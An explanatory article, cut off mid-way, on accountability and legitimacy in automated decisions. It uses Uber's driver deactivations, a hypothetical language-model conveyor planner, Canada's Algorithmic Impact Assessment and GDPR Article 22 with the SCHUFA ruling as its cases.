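# Accountability in automated decisions: judging and controlling what AI systems do in context

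## What accountability, legitimacy and a control loop are

Accountability in automated decisions concerns who must answer for what software decides or does, to whom, and what happens if their answer is inadequate. The software may make decisions about people, such as who gets credit, benefits or bail, or it may send commands to machines, where a wrong action can injure someone before anyone has time to object. Lawyers, political philosophers and control engineers have each worked on parts of the problem.

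The ride-hailing company Uber used software that deactivated drivers' accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), the software deactivated accounts temporarily when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings fell too low, and permanently when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company, which disputes part of this description and has appealed.

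The other case is a hypothetical but plausible one from a factory. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assembly station where a planner built on a language model decides to restart an idle conveyor. The model takes about a second to decide, and the proposal may then wait for a person to confirm it. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command that reaches the machine is still well formed, but the operator's hands may be in the way.

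Suspending a driver is an *automated decision*, meaning a choice about a person or case that software produces, whether or not a human confirms it. European data protection law is stricter about decisions made without human involvement, which is why the Uber case depended on whether a human had taken part. Restarting the conveyor is a *control action*, meaning a command that a controller sends to change the state of a physical or digital process. The categories overlap because a decision to suspend a driver takes effect only when a system switches off the account.

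Both actions belong to a *control loop*, the repeated cycle of sensing a state, choosing an action, carrying it out and sensing the result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and describes how each can fail. Sensing can be distorted or lag behind events, decision-making can be too rigid, and an intervention can come at the wrong time. The factory planner chose sensibly given the state it had sensed, but its intervention came too late. The loop around the driver has a different weakness. A mistaken permanent deactivation cuts off the data that might have exposed the mistake, because a driver without an account gives no rides and so collects no new ratings.

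### Accountability

The word "accountability" began in bookkeeping. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) recounts that in 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them instead. The word has also acquired many meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it.

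Some of the confusion about accountability comes from using the word in two senses. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in officials and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can hold an actor to account. People disagree about what the virtue requires, but an outsider can check whether the mechanism exists.

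Bovens defines the mechanism as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a manager or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or an audit office. The entries below identify these elements in the two cases. Those for the factory are what we would expect, since the example stops before anyone is hurt.

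| Element | The driver's account | The conveyor |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Uber, which ran the software | The manufacturer that let the planner issue restarts, perhaps with the planner's supplier |
| Forum | The Dutch data protection authority; on appeal, the courts | A safety manager inside the plant; a labour inspector or court after an injury |
| Duty to explain and justify | Comes from data protection law | Comes from safety law and from whatever rules the plant has set |
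| Questioning | The authority investigated together with its French counterpart | The forum asks why a restart went out after a pause |
| Judgment | The authority found the automation unlawful and the information given to drivers insufficient | The forum decides whether anyone was entitled to restart a paused line |
| Consequences | A fine of almost €825 million, under appeal | Loss of the planner's permission to restart, a penalty, compensation |

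The forum row does not include the drivers. They could complain, but a body with the power to judge became involved only after a French human rights association took their complaint to CNIL, the French data protection authority. The case then went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European base there. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the procedure. Uber justified its conduct by saying, in a news report carried by Euronext, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. Accountability does not require the forum to accept such an answer, or the actor to be at fault. Forums also approve accounts, and sometimes reward the people who give them.

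Writers disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of them separates being held to account from volunteering information, though the forum need not impose any. Bovens also prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", since an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still obtain redress. The broader term matters for the factory, where withdrawing the planner's permission would probably do more good than a fine.

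Automation makes it harder to tell who made a decision. Public administration has long had a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. Software adds to this problem. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that software disperses accountability because the decision seems to come from no one. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal. The planner is part of such a system. The manufacturer wanted the conveyor running and chose a planner to run it, so the manufacturer is the natural place to start when asking who is accountable.

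Cranefield and Oren think that software agents could take part in accountability. They imagine an earthquake rescue in which a human operator questions robots about a late delivery, learns which rule held them up, and changes the rule. The scenario is fictional, but software can plausibly answer questions and accept corrections. It is much less clear what it would mean to penalize a conveyor planner. A planner can supply part of the account, but the company remains the actor that owes it.

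Bovens also describes a "problem of many eyes", in which several forums can question the same actor, each by its own criteria, so the actor can satisfy one and fail another. A data protection authority looks at how Uber handled drivers' data and made its decisions, while a court in an employment dispute would look at the working relationship.

Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability:

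- **Responsibility** has a forward-looking sense, the obligation to perform a task, and a backward-looking one, a link between someone's behaviour and a result. Neither needs a forum. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick: by not taking the empty seat between two strangers on a bus, a passenger may be responsible for their eventual marriage, and nobody will ask the passenger to account for it. The reverse also happens. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that under strict liability, which attaches without fault, a party can be accountable without being morally responsible.
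- **Liability** is exposure to the legal consequences of breaking a rule or causing a loss. An insurer might pay an injured operator in full without anyone ever explaining why the conveyor moved.
- **Transparency** makes information available. If Uber published its deactivation rules, journalists and drivers could read them, but publication alone obliges no particular body to examine the rules and obliges Uber to answer no questions about them. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition that can feed a forum with facts.

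Control is wider than accountability. An emergency stop button, for example, controls the conveyor without requiring anyone to give reasons. Accountability mostly works after the event, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* stresses, even where a forum monitors the conduct as it happens. It still shapes conduct in advance, because actors who expect questions adjust what they do. Plant managers who expect an inspector to ask about restarts have a reason to make the planner check for a pause. But the check has to be part of the control loop so that it can act before the belt moves.

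### Legitimacy

A forum has to judge more than whether the software was accurate. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power, meaning the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Uber has such power over a driver who depends on its app. Lazar holds that this power always needs justifying, because it exposes people to wrongful interference, sets some above others, and takes decisions away from the group. The justification has to answer three questions.

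The "what" question is whether the power serves the right ends. Keeping fraudulent drivers away from passengers and keeping a production line moving are both good ends. The "how" question is whether the holder uses the power in the right way. For Lazar, this includes using no more power than the purpose requires, following rules that people know in advance, treating like cases alike, letting people see the evidence and defend themselves, and being open to challenge afterwards. A driver who learns of a suspension only when the app stops working can object to how the power was used, even if the suspicion of fraud was correct. The "who" question is whether this party has the right to exercise the power at all, and in Lazar's view doing the job well does not establish that right.

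Lazar writes about power over people, especially power that governs them. The questions also apply to the conveyor because a person is standing next to it. The end is acceptable, and whether the manner is right depends on things like a warning before the belt starts. The "who" question is harder, because a manufacturer may well have authorised the planner to restart a conveyor that is waiting for parts, but not to overrule a person who has stopped the line.

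*Legitimacy*, broadly, is whether the holder of a power is entitled to use it in a given way and for a given purpose. Writers use the term differently. Lazar uses "procedural legitimacy" for how power is used and "proper authority" for who may use it, while Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, tie legitimacy only to who may use it and criticise other work on automated decisions for repeatedly replacing legitimacy with fairness, accuracy or efficiency. The broad definition leaves open which theory could ground the entitlement, whether consent, public reason or democratic authorisation.

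All of this concerns *normative* legitimacy, whether the power is justified. *Perceived* legitimacy, which Stone and Mittelstadt call "descriptive", is whether people believe the power is justified, and researchers measure it with surveys and experiments. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the two can differ, citing Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which the public thought upstanding until their misconduct came out. They expect the gap to be wider for automated systems because people stop questioning a service once it is part of daily life, software looks objective, and companies often keep the workings secret. So a survey of whether drivers accept automated suspensions would not show whether Uber was entitled to make them.

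Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice, because a firm that people regard as illegitimate faces lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note, and activists can use that pressure to force real changes. The two senses of legitimacy are easy to confuse. Their chapter says that firms need people to perceive their power as legitimate, and a little later defines legitimacy as whether automation is morally justifiable. Showing that people perceive a firm's power as legitimate takes different evidence from showing that automation is morally justifiable.

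An action or decision can pass one test and fail another. It can be *authorised but unjustified*. *OperAItor* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate chemical plants, describes checks on an agent's authority, the plant's operating mode and the required procedure. An action can pass all of these checks and still have an undesirable effect on the process, because none of them predicts what the action will physically do. A decision can also be *accurate but illegitimate*. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine someone who would manage a friend's money better than the friend does but has no right to manage it. Finally, an action can be *safe but unaccountable*. Suppose the planner restarts the conveyor for a year without hurting anyone, but the plant keeps no record of the restarts and nobody has a duty to explain them. No forum can then find out whether the good results came from sound design or luck.

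### Why the same command can be right or wrong

The restart command is identical before and after the operator's pause, but its *context* has changed. Context means the facts that can alter whether an action is justified, such as its target, scope, timing and authority, and the current state of the process. For a driver's suspension, these include whether it targets the right driver or another with a similar name, whether it lasts a day or is permanent, whether it starts in the middle of a shift, whether the authority covers only temporary measures, and whether the driver has already sent in an explanation. A change in any one of these can make a defensible suspension indefensible.

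Let *J*(*a*, *c*) mean that action *a* is justified in context *c*. A written policy that only lists permitted commands treats *J* as if it depended on *a* alone. Operating rules for hazardous plants already take into account both the command and the state of the plant. In *OperAItor*, an agent may change a supervisory setpoint (the controller's target value) if the control loop is in automatic operation and someone has verified its measurement, but not in emergency mode.

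Data can also leave out a fact needed to make the right decision. According to the report carried by Euronext, Uber's systems suspended some drivers after their trips were flagged as unnecessary detours to inflate fares. A long route looks the same in the trip record whether the driver was padding the fare or avoiding a closed road. Without data on the closure, software can apply its rule correctly and still suspend an honest driver, and measuring the distance more accurately would not prevent this.

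In the factory, the missing fact did not yet exist when the planner decided. If the planner decides at time *t*₁ and the command takes effect at *t*₂, then *J*(*restart*, *c*(*t*₁)) can be true while *J*(*restart*, *c*(*t*₂)) is false. The interval between *t*₁ and *t*₂ is the *execution gap*, though D'Agati and colleagues use that name for the failure itself, which is the release of an action that was admissible when proposed but no longer is. A faster planner would shorten the interval, but an operator could still press pause a millisecond after the decision. Delay matters less for some commands than for others. A stop command that reaches an already paused conveyor changes nothing, but a restart command sets the belt moving.

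## Deciding whether a decision should be automated at all

Uber could have left suspensions to its staff, and the factory's manufacturer could have had an operator restart the conveyor by hand. Even where the law permits automation, somebody has to decide whether to use it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that this decision comes before questions of bias. Making facial analysis equally accurate for every racial group, for example, does not address objections to its oppressive uses.

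Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think automated decision-making should be compared with a bureaucracy rather than with a single human decision-maker. One person rarely decides alone who gets a loan, a job or a college place. Bureaucracies make these decisions under written rules, often with some way to correct mistakes, and they have these protections because individuals make errors and are hard to understand. A company that automates a decision and removes the protections therefore can't rely on the common defence that humans can also be biased and hard to understand.

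### Arbitrariness and the three forms of automation

Bureaucratic rules exist partly to prevent arbitrary decisions. Drawing on Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, the chapter distinguishes two senses of "arbitrary". A decision can be arbitrary because people apply the rules inconsistently, as when two drivers with identical records are treated differently because different employees handled their cases. It can also be arbitrary because there is no good reason for the rule itself, as when a track coach always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Governments often have a legal duty to show that their rules serve a purpose. Companies mostly don't, though Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think anyone making high-stakes decisions owes a justification to the people affected.

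Automation can reduce either kind of arbitrariness, depending on its form. In the simplest form, programmers translate existing rules into code, such as a rule that deactivates every driver whose rating stays below a threshold. The program treats identical records identically, but it applies the threshold to everyone even if the threshold makes no sense. The code may also depart from the rule. Programmers make mistakes, and when a policy is vague they have to decide what it means, which amounts to making policy without the authority to do so. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over twenty years because of flawed software.

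A faithful translation into code can also fail, because the program uses only the facts its designers anticipated. Arkansas used software to assess whether people with illnesses qualified for a state-provided caregiver, and one field asked about foot problems. An assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee. The entry was literally true but badly misleading. A caseworker with some discretion could have seen what it meant, but the program could use only the entry. The driver who took a long route around a closed road has the same problem if the software has no field for the closure.

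The second form uses machine learning to imitate human judgments. Developers train a model on past human decisions, such as the marks teachers gave to essays, and the model learns to produce similar ones. This can smooth out differences between strict and lenient teachers, but it can also reproduce their prejudices while making them look objective. The model may also produce similar marks using different criteria. Good writers tend to have large vocabularies, so a model that rewards unusual words may usually match the teachers' marks without assessing whether an essay is logical or true.

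In the third form, which the chapter calls *predictive optimization*, decision-makers choose a target, such as first-year college grades, and an algorithm works out the rule. It finds which facts about past students predicted the target and how much weight each should have. This addresses the second kind of arbitrariness, since a criterion like shoe colour should drop out unless it predicts the target. It also forces an organisation to state what it is trying to achieve. But the rule is only as good as the target, and colleges want more from their students than high grades. Some criteria also seem unfair even though they predict well. A death in the family may make an insurance claim more likely, yet many US states limit how far car insurers can count such misfortunes against a customer.

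The conveyor planner doesn't fit neatly into any of these forms, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan devised for decisions about people. The manufacturer still has a similar choice, since it could replace the planner with a coded rule that restarts the belt when parts arrive and nobody has pressed pause. Such a rule would be far easier to check than a language model, but it would handle unforeseen situations badly.

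### The case against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes the most sustained argument against the third form. It defines that form a little more narrowly, as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. This definition would cover a model that suspended drivers because they seemed likely to commit fraud next month, but not a fixed ratings threshold.

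Wang and colleagues searched 387 sources, including reports, news stories, academic papers and descriptions of modelling competitions, and found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization. They chose eight that were widespread and had serious effects on people's lives. These tools predict outcomes such as crime before trial, child maltreatment, job performance and loan repayment. Their developers typically promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and the study tested those promises against seven critiques.

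| Critique | The problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is not intervention | An accurate forecast doesn't show which action would help, and the action can change the outcome | Setting high bail for a defendant who seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely |
| Target and goal differ | Developers predict something they can measure in place of what they care about | Optum's ImpactPro predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their medical needs |
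| The population shifts | The people in the training data differ from the people the tool judges | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people |
| Prediction has limits | Many outcomes depend on chance or on facts nobody recorded | Epic claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis tool, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect; a later study found 0.63 |
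| Errors differ between groups | Technical fixes don't remove the underlying inequality | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after critics found racial bias in a similar one |
| Decisions are hard to contest | Good explanations and appeals use up the promised savings | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and many had no recourse |
| People adapt to the measure | Once a measure decides something, people have a reason to game it | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have rewarded patients for neglecting their own |

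The problem of unequal errors is partly arithmetic. Suppose that police later re-arrest 50 of 100 defendants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, a tool that flags defendants as high risk catches 60% of those who will be re-arrested, and 60% of its flags are correct. In group A it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 50 who would not be re-arrested. In group B it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10% of the 80 who would not be. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a defendant who would not be re-arrested is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. As long as the groups' re-arrest rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, adjusting the tool to equalise one of these figures will make another unequal.

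Wang and colleagues found some evidence that all seven critiques apply to each of the eight tools, but they marked 34 of the 56 combinations of tool and critique in their draft as resting on partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for the life insurance tool Velogica. They blame this partly on company secrecy, which is reasonable, but secrecy doesn't establish that a tool is flawed. They also chose the eight tools because their decisions have serious consequences, so we can't tell from their results how common the flaws are among less consequential systems.

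Wang and colleagues propose shifting the burden of proof from campaigners, who now have to show that a tool does harm, to developers, who would have to show that it avoids the seven flaws before anyone uses it. To help with this, they wrote a rubric of 27 questions, two to five for each flaw. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a short summary of the research, recommends the rubric to developers as well as to activists.

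Questions like these expose several problems with COMPAS, a tool that Northpointe sells to American courts for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime or fail to appear, but nobody can observe every crime, so COMPAS predicts re-arrest, a measure distorted by heavier policing of Black people. Reminding defendants of their court dates reduces failures to appear, but a risk score can't show that such an intervention would help. A linear model that used two facts about each defendant was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which used 137. Errors in criminal records have led to wrong decisions, and Wang and colleagues report that defendants cannot change or challenge the data. Defendants may also be able to game the tool, because its questionnaire asks whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal, and the safer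 answer is easy to guess.

Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in a draft of their paper. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they instead say that the concerns cause it to fail on its own terms. The later wording fits the evidence better, because whether a tool delivers what its developers promised is a separate question from whether anyone was entitled to use it.

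### Whether people or written rules would do better

Rejecting a flawed tool helps only if whatever replaces it is better. Human judgment is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and written rules have failings too. In their chapter, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing assistance. Housing authorities gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents, and rarely explained why, though helping those households seems closer to the programme's purpose. Building a predictive model would at least have required the authorities to specify the outcome it should predict.

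Some researchers also think Wang and colleagues are too pessimistic about prediction. In *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, Grote and Buchholz argue that purely predictive models can usefully guide policy under certain conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues had argued earlier that many policy problems require only a forecast, just as a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, where a model could identify patients likely to die too soon to benefit. They estimated that giving the riskiest tenth's operations to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived long enough to benefit.

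Wang and colleagues object that this means nearly four mistaken postponements for every correct one. Postponing these surgeries might still be worthwhile if the other patients gained much more from surgery, but a forecast of who will die doesn't show who would gain most. They say they have found no real policy problem that resembles the umbrella example.

Wang and colleagues also suggest replacements. Simple formulas that people can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. When there are too few places for everyone, an organisation could hold a lottery among those who meet a minimum standard. Or it could use broad categories, as the United States did with the first COVID-19 vaccines. Age groups captured much of the medical risk, the public could understand and argue about the order, and officials could put healthcare workers near the front partly to recognise the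 dangers they had faced. No replacement suits every decision, and a lottery would be a terrible way to set bail or suspend drivers. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm.

Whether to automate a decision also depends on the stakes. Banks use statistical models to spot stolen credit cards, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan see little wrong with this, since US law limits the customer's loss to $50 under certain conditions and the bank bears most of the cost of errors. Suspending a driver is more serious because it can take away the driver's income, and it is worse for drivers who have no comparable work available. For such decisions, a company should have to show that its software beats a feasible alternative, with the cost of proper appeals included in the comparison.

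### The organisation around the algorithm

Comparing error rates can still miss much of what happens to people. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) critically reviews a decade of algorithmic fairness research, including Narayanan's own. Much of that research followed a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that the investigation had found no racial gap. Courts would still be jailing people for what they might do, and many people would still object.

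Companies that sell hiring software, for example, routinely advertise that it has passed a bias audit. As far as Narayanan knows, none of them has let independent researchers test whether the software can identify good employees. One video-interview tool, Retorio, gave the same applicant a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that could treat every demographic group equally and still be bad at identifying good employees. Employers also use such tools mainly for retail and call-centre jobs, and seldom for the engineers who build them, so the indignity falls mostly on people with lower incomes, a pattern that a fairness statistic for one tool can't show.

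Narayanan would have researchers study the whole organisation, including its staff, procedures and appeals. For Uber, this would mean asking who reviews a fraud flag, how long drivers wait for a reply, and whether the reviewers have time to look at the evidence. Researchers could not answer these questions by finding equal rates of mistaken suspension across ethnic groups. Such statistics are still useful. By Narayanan's own account, Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening tool after finding that it was biased against one gender, and public pressure about discrimination has led other companies to fix problems. Narayanan also concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements like these delay deeper reform.

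One remedy is to ask whether a predictive tool is valid before asking whether it is fair. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, borrow the concept of validity from the social sciences, where researchers have long worried about whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They turn it into questions for people deciding whether to build such a tool at all.

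### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

An organisation may have no right to judge people with an automated tool, even if the tool is valid, accurate and fair and the organisation is well run. Stone and Mittelstadt accuse other writers, including Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, of confusing this question of entitlement with accuracy or fairness. Someone who confuses them may conclude that improving its model gives a company the right to judge people.

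The charge is partly fair. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan ask decision-makers to establish legitimacy by justifying their targets, checking accuracy and allowing recourse, all of which concern how and why they use their power. The charge applies less to Wang and colleagues, who treat accuracy, fairness and efficiency as minimum conditions, as Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge. Wang and colleagues also object to who holds power, because governments hand policymaking to private vendors when they buy software. Stone and Mittelstadt also accept that misusing power can destroy an entitlement to it that came with limits. For example, if a regulator licensed a company to suspend drivers only for well-founded suspicion, using a wildly inaccurate tool would exceed the licence. Accuracy can therefore be necessary for legitimacy without being enough to create it.

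An automated system needs a new entitlement only when it gives power to somebody new or changes the power itself. COMPAS did both, since it gave Northpointe influence over who goes to jail and led judges to rely on scores they couldn't inspect. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a company with a legitimate power to dismiss people keeps that power when it starts using software. But if Uber bought a fraud model from another firm, that firm's engineers would have a say in which drivers lose their accounts, though no driver ever dealt with them.

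They consider three possible sources of entitlement.

**Consent** works when people know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. Automated systems tend to meet neither condition. People often don't know that a system is judging them, and many would not understand it even after a careful explanation. A defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use COMPAS, and a family may have only one public school nearby. People with less money have fewer alternatives, so relying on consent leaves them most exposed to illegitimate systems. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can justify low-stakes systems at most. Drivers may accept Uber's terms, but that means little if they don't know how the software chooses whom to suspend or can't earn a similar income another way.

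**Public reason** comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Those essentials have to rest on reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies can share, such as equal basic rights. Reuben Binns proposed that such reasons could also settle disputes over algorithms. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that these reasons are too general. Everybody may agree that defendants deserve equal respect and still disagree about how many harmless people a court should detain to prevent one crime. Stone and Mittelstadt make an exception for groups whose members share many beliefs, such as some professions. The factory may be such a group, since its engineers and operators could probably all agree that no software should restart a line that a person has stopped.

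**Democratic authorisation** gives everyone an equal say over who holds power and under what limits. Stone and Mittelstadt favour this source of legitimacy and answer three objections to it. The public can't vote on every system, but elected representatives can act for them if voters choose them on clear policies and can contest what they do. Most voters aren't experts, but they don't have to make technical decisions. Legislatures and regulators already set the rules for insurers without setting each customer's premium, and could do the same for automated decisions. The third objection is that inequality gives some people much more influence than others in real democracies. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this and conclude that legitimacy comes in degrees.

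Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* that a policy can be illegitimate even with majority approval if it is too harmful or too poorly reasoned. In their view, legitimacy depends on good reasons as well as on the will of the people. If a democratically enacted law let platforms suspend drivers without any evidence, the suspended drivers, though a minority, would still have a serious complaint.

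### What people's beliefs can prove

A simpler approach is to ask people what they think of automated decisions. Waldman and Martin complain, in a 2022 paper that Stone and Mittelstadt quote, that writers on accountability have neglected this empirical question. Martin and Waldman's later *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2023), which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites, is about how the process and outcome of an AI decision affect how legitimate people think it is. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan draw on Tom Tyler's research into how citizens judge legal procedures to suggest that people may approve of a process that isn't especially accurate, provided they can understand and contest it. They also cite a study by Binns and colleagues to support the idea that removing humans can make people feel that an institution doesn't respect them.

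An experiment can show what makes people see a decision as legitimate. Researchers could randomly divide volunteers into two groups, have both read about a driver suspended from an app, and tell only one group that the driver can appeal. If that group rates the suspension as more legitimate, the mention of an appeal caused the difference. The result would help a company predict complaints, but it would not show that the appeals process works or that drivers who depend on the app would react as the volunteers did.

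It also would not settle whether the company is entitled to suspend anyone, since perceived and normative legitimacy can differ. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that people who call a system legitimate believe it meets some standard, so researchers have to find out which standard those people have in mind and whether the system meets it.

Evidence about people's beliefs can do more to refute a claim of legitimacy than to support one. If Uber defended its suspensions by saying that drivers had consented, a survey showing that most drivers did not know software could suspend them would be strong evidence against informed consent, but finding that drivers were happy with the arrangement would not establish that they had understood it or had any choice.

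### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to work through many of these questions in an assessment, which they must complete and publish before putting an automated system into production. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this requirement also applies to systems that only support a decision. The directive would not cover a private company like Uber.

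The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire. The current version, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department has taken to manage the risk. The questions cover why the department wants to automate, whether it needs new legal authority, how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse them. The risk answers add up to a raw score of at most 169, and the mitigation answers to at most 77. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage, places the project at one of four levels: up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

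Suppose a federal department licensed drivers and wanted software to suspend licences for suspected fraud. The scores below are invented, but the maximums are those of the current tool.

| Area | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | 4 | 8 |
| Impact | 30 | 52 |
| Data | 32 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **95** | **169** |
| Consultations | 7 | 10 |
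| De-risking and mitigation measures | 55 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **62** | **77** |

The project's raw score is 56% of the maximum, which would put it at Level III. But its mitigation score is 62 out of 77, or 80.5%, which is just enough for the deduction. The deduction lowers the project's score to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum of 169, which puts it at Level II. With one fewer mitigation point, it would have stayed at Level III.

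At Level II, the department must arrange a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Levels II and III require at least one expert reviewer (Government of Canada, 2025). At every level, the department must consult its lawyers before development begins, test the system, monitor its results, and give people a way to challenge decisions. It must also complete the questionnaire early in the design phase and again before launch, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Higher levels have stricter requirements, including more human involvement in decisions, so the single mitigation point could affect how much say a person has in each suspension.

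Published assessments used earlier versions of the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and their total scores are not comparable. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that manages employment insurance work show a raw score of 30 and Level I, which required no peer review or public notice. Its results for a system to reduce an employment insurance backlog show a lower score, 27, but a higher level. The Government of Canada (2023) gave an immigration system a score of 52 and Level II, and noted that the department might keep the system's rules secret to protect the integrity of immigration. Applicants would find it hard to contest a decision made under rules they can't see, but the assessment at least discloses that the rules may be secret.

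The tool may understate the risks of new technology. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that knows little about a vendor's model could get a lower risk score than one that has studied it closely. The tool also sets no score above which a department must abandon a project. Even a Level IV score leads only to a list of required safeguards, though officials can still drop the idea after answering the questions about purpose and authority.

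## Meeting the legal tests for automated decisions about people

Canada's directive binds federal departments but not private companies. European data protection law binds both public bodies and private companies, and it gives rights to the people being assessed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, covers automated decisions in Article 22. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this kind of rule to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

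Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and its effect is serious enough. If all three conditions are met, a lawyer then asks whether an exception applies and whether the company has the required safeguards. If any condition is not met, the rest of the GDPR still applies. Restarting the factory conveyor falls outside Article 22 because it is not a decision about anyone's personal data.

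### Whether there is a decision

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the leading case on its meaning concerns a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to lenders. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a woman known as OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but claimed that the factors it used and their weights were trade secrets. It also said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

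The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be a decision. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, the CJEU ruled that it could. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score plays a determining role, and the agency that produces it has made a decision under Article 22.

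The CJEU was worried about a gap in the law. If the court had treated the bank as the only decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The ruling matters to any platform that buys fraud detection from another firm. If the platform suspended nearly every driver whom the vendor scored as high risk, the vendor's scoring would probably itself be a decision, and the vendor would have to give drivers the protections of Article 22. But the CJEU set no percentage at which reliance on a score counts as strong. A score that staff regularly set aside after looking at other evidence might not count as a decision, so a lawyer would want to know how often they do this.

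### Whether it is solely automated and how much it matters

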